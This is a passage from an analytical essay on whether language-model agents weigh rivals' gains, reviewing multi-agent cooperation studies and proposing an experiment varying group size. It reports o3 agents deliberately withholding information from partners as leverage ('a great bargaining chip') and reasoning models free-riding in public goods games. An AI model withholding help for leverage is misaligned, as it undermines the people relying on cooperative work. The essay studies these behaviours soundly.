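Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini had trouble mainly with cooperating, since they did well once a program answered the requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini had trouble with the work itself.

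The case is strongest for o3. The researchers searched the agents' written reasoning from each round for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting their own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

It seems doubtful that o3-mini withheld deliberately. Only 0.1% of its notes contained such phrases, and in the ordinary game it answered about 95% of requests. Its output fell by two thirds when a program began to send every possible request each round, but the same might happen to a willing agent that couldn't keep up with so many messages.

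Even o3's behaviour doesn't clearly show a relative-gains concern. An agent that withholds information as a bargaining chip hopes to trade it for something it needs, and so to increase its own gain. An agent that wanted its rivals to fail would have a reason to withhold information even when nobody could offer anything in return, but the experiment has no such condition.

The researchers also tried hiding the other agents' revenues, which should raise output if agents withhold information because they are comparing revenues. Output rose by 49% for GPT-5-mini, which answered 58% of requests, up from 45%. It rose by 22% for o3, though o3 answered fewer requests, and fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. Of the three, GPT-5-mini is therefore the most likely to have withheld information out of rivalry. But the same change also removed system messages and the agents' memory of their own earlier reasoning,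 so hiding revenues may not have caused these results.

Paying agents $1,000 for each piece they shared had a much larger effect on o3, whose output nearly tripled. This is what one would expect from an agent that doesn't care about its rivals at all, because it has no reason of its own to share until someone pays it. It's also compatible with a relative-gains concern. If each piece is worth a quarter of a task, or $2,500, to the agent that receives it, sharing has a payoff of

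$$1{,}000 - \frac{r}{N} \times 2{,}500$$

This expression is positive at any $r$ up to 1 when an agent has nine rivals, but negative when it has one rival and $r$ is above 0.4. Offering the same bonus to groups of two and ten could therefore reveal dilution, but Yadav and colleagues didn't test pairs. Without the bonus, the first term is zero, and any agent with a positive $r$ should refuse to share, no matter how many rivals it has.

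### Ten agents and twenty

Yadav and colleagues compared groups of 10 and 20 agents. They report that "pipeline efficiency", the share of completable tasks that agents submit, fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini.

These figures exaggerate the fall. For every model, the 20-agent figure equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, which is about what perfect play achieves with 20 agents. That's a different measure from the one for ten agents. If we divide the ten-agent results by 200 in the same way, the fall is from 80.5% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 51.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. Output per agent tells the same story:

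| Model | Tasks per agent in a group of 10 | Tasks per agent in a group of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.1 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.2 | 10.2 |
| o3-mini | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

DeepSeek-R1's results varied so much between runs that its large fall is uncertain, and o3's small rise is well within the margin of error.

The declines probably came from the burden of coordination, since each agent in a larger group has more messages to read and more partners to track. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents sent 3.1 messages per completed task in the smaller group and 4.3 in the larger one. Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *COOP²* that adding agents doesn't guarantee better performance. Their test environments limit total time, so an agent that spends longer talking or waiting has less time to work.

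This burden is separate from dilution, which concerns how much an agent minds a rival's gain. The two could have opposite effects. Agents in a group of 20 might be more willing to help any one rival but still complete fewer tasks each because they overlook requests. A change in output, whether up or down, therefore isn't evidence for or against Snidal's argument.

The share of requests that agents answer would be a better measure of their willingness. But for every model, and for the program that always shares, the reported share in the 20-agent group is almost exactly 85% of the share in the smaller group. The 20-agent figures may therefore not be independent measurements, so they are not good evidence that the agents' motives changed.

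Yang and colleagues' framework records which requirement a group failed to meet, for example that two agents must lift an object at the same moment. Combined with the agents' plans and messages, this record could help distinguish an agent that tried to help but arrived late from one that never intended to come.

### Public goods and alliances

In a public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), cooperation was extremely high in groups of only GPT-4o agents and fell as the researchers replaced those agents with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In mixed groups, the reasoning model o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it contributed less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also reports that reasoning models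 become free-riders.

But free-riding raises both a player's own payoff and its lead, so it doesn't show which of the two the player wants. The experimenter could separate the two motives by multiplying the fund by more than the number of players. If four players each get back 1.5 units for every unit that anyone contributes, the choice is like publishing the software fix, and an agent should contribute only if its $r$ is below 1/3.

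Models may also respond to things other than payoffs. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation in a public goods game fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which tests groups of six that must avoid a shared loss, cites a finding that models' contributions can stay the same when the fund returns nothing. If a model contributes regardless of the return, we can't use its contributions to measure how much its rivals' gains affect its choices.

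Few of these studies vary group size. *The Hunger Game Debate* does, but it includes no deals between pairs of agents to compare with its debates.

Games with alliances come closer to Snidal's subject. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for a fixed number of supply centres on a map of Europe. Two players alone could not both gain, but with seven, two can ally and take centres from a third. Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, combined a language model with planning software and negotiated such alliances well enough to play at a human level. This shows that AI agents can cooperate in a highly competitive game when there are others to cooperate against. The standard game always has seven players, so it can't show how cooperation depends on the number of players. Payne leaves crises with more than two parties to future work.

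Another approach is to ask models for advice. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, gave seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 400 foreign policy scenarios. A quarter of them concerned alliances, and each of these offered a choice between balancing against a possible threat and one of three alternatives: siding with the stronger power, leaving others to deal with the threat, or seeking dominance.

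All seven models recommended balancing most often. The design favours this result, because balancing was an option in every question and each alternative appeared in only some. If the alternatives were equally common, a model that chose at random would pick balancing half the time and each alternative a sixth of the time. A preference for balancing would still matter for AI agents, because agents that balance pay special attention to the strongest rival, which weakens dilution.

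The models also recommended cooperation more than 75% of the time for each of the five main countries in the study, but the questions weren't designed to isolate relative gains. In one example, a government must decide whether to accept a trade deal that would lower prices but might eliminate domestic jobs. The question doesn't specify whether the other country would gain more. A model could recommend this deal at any value of $r$, depending on what it assumed about the other country's gain.

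### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would keep the deals the same and change only the number of rivals. In half the trials, A's partner would gain 15 units and the other rivals would get nothing. In the other half, every rival would gain 15. The experimenter would vary A's own gain to find the smallest amount that A accepts.

It is difficult to give A a relative-gains weight without also telling it how to compare itself with its rivals. If the experimenter gave A the working formula, the test would only show whether A can calculate an average. It would be better to add a final round in which agents can use their resources to attack each other. The experimenter could start with two agents and adjust the danger until A demanded at least 12 units when its partner gained 15, which corresponds to an $r$ of 0.8. The experimenter could then add more rivals under the same rules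 of attack.

The smallest gain A should accept depends on how it compares itself with them:

| How A treats its rivals' gains | Partner gains 15: 1, 2 and 10 rivals | Every rival gains 15: 1, 2 and 10 rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averages them | 12, 6 and 1.2 | 12, 12 and 12 |
| Adds them up | 12, 12 and 12 | 12, 24 and 120 |
| Watches only the strongest, if all start equal | 12, 12 and 12 | 12, 12 and 12 |

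Snidal's argument predicts the first row. The result could depend on whether an agent can attack only one rival at a time or reach all of them with a single attack, so the experimenter should test both. Comparing the two would show whether the kind of weapon matters as much as the number of rivals.

A should make a single decision, with every agent's gain listed in the prompt and no messages to answer, so that coordination doesn't affect the results. A second set of trials should leave out the final round, so that A has no instrumental reason to care about its rivals' gains. If A's demands still change with the number of rivals, the cause must be the prompt or a preference for winning. The experimenter could then vary the prompt's wording and language, hide the rivals' totals, and compare copies of one model with a mixture of models.

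The test would require only 1,200 decisions from one model for each size of offer. Three group sizes, two kinds of gain, and versions with and without the final round make twelve conditions. With 100 decisions in each condition, the standard error of an acceptance rate would be at most 5 percentage points.

None of the experiments described here makes this comparison, and no published one seems to, although a recent or little-known study may exist. Yadav and colleagues already have most of what they would need for a simpler version. They could keep the bonus for sharing, add groups of two, and compare sending a piece to one agent with sending it to all of them.
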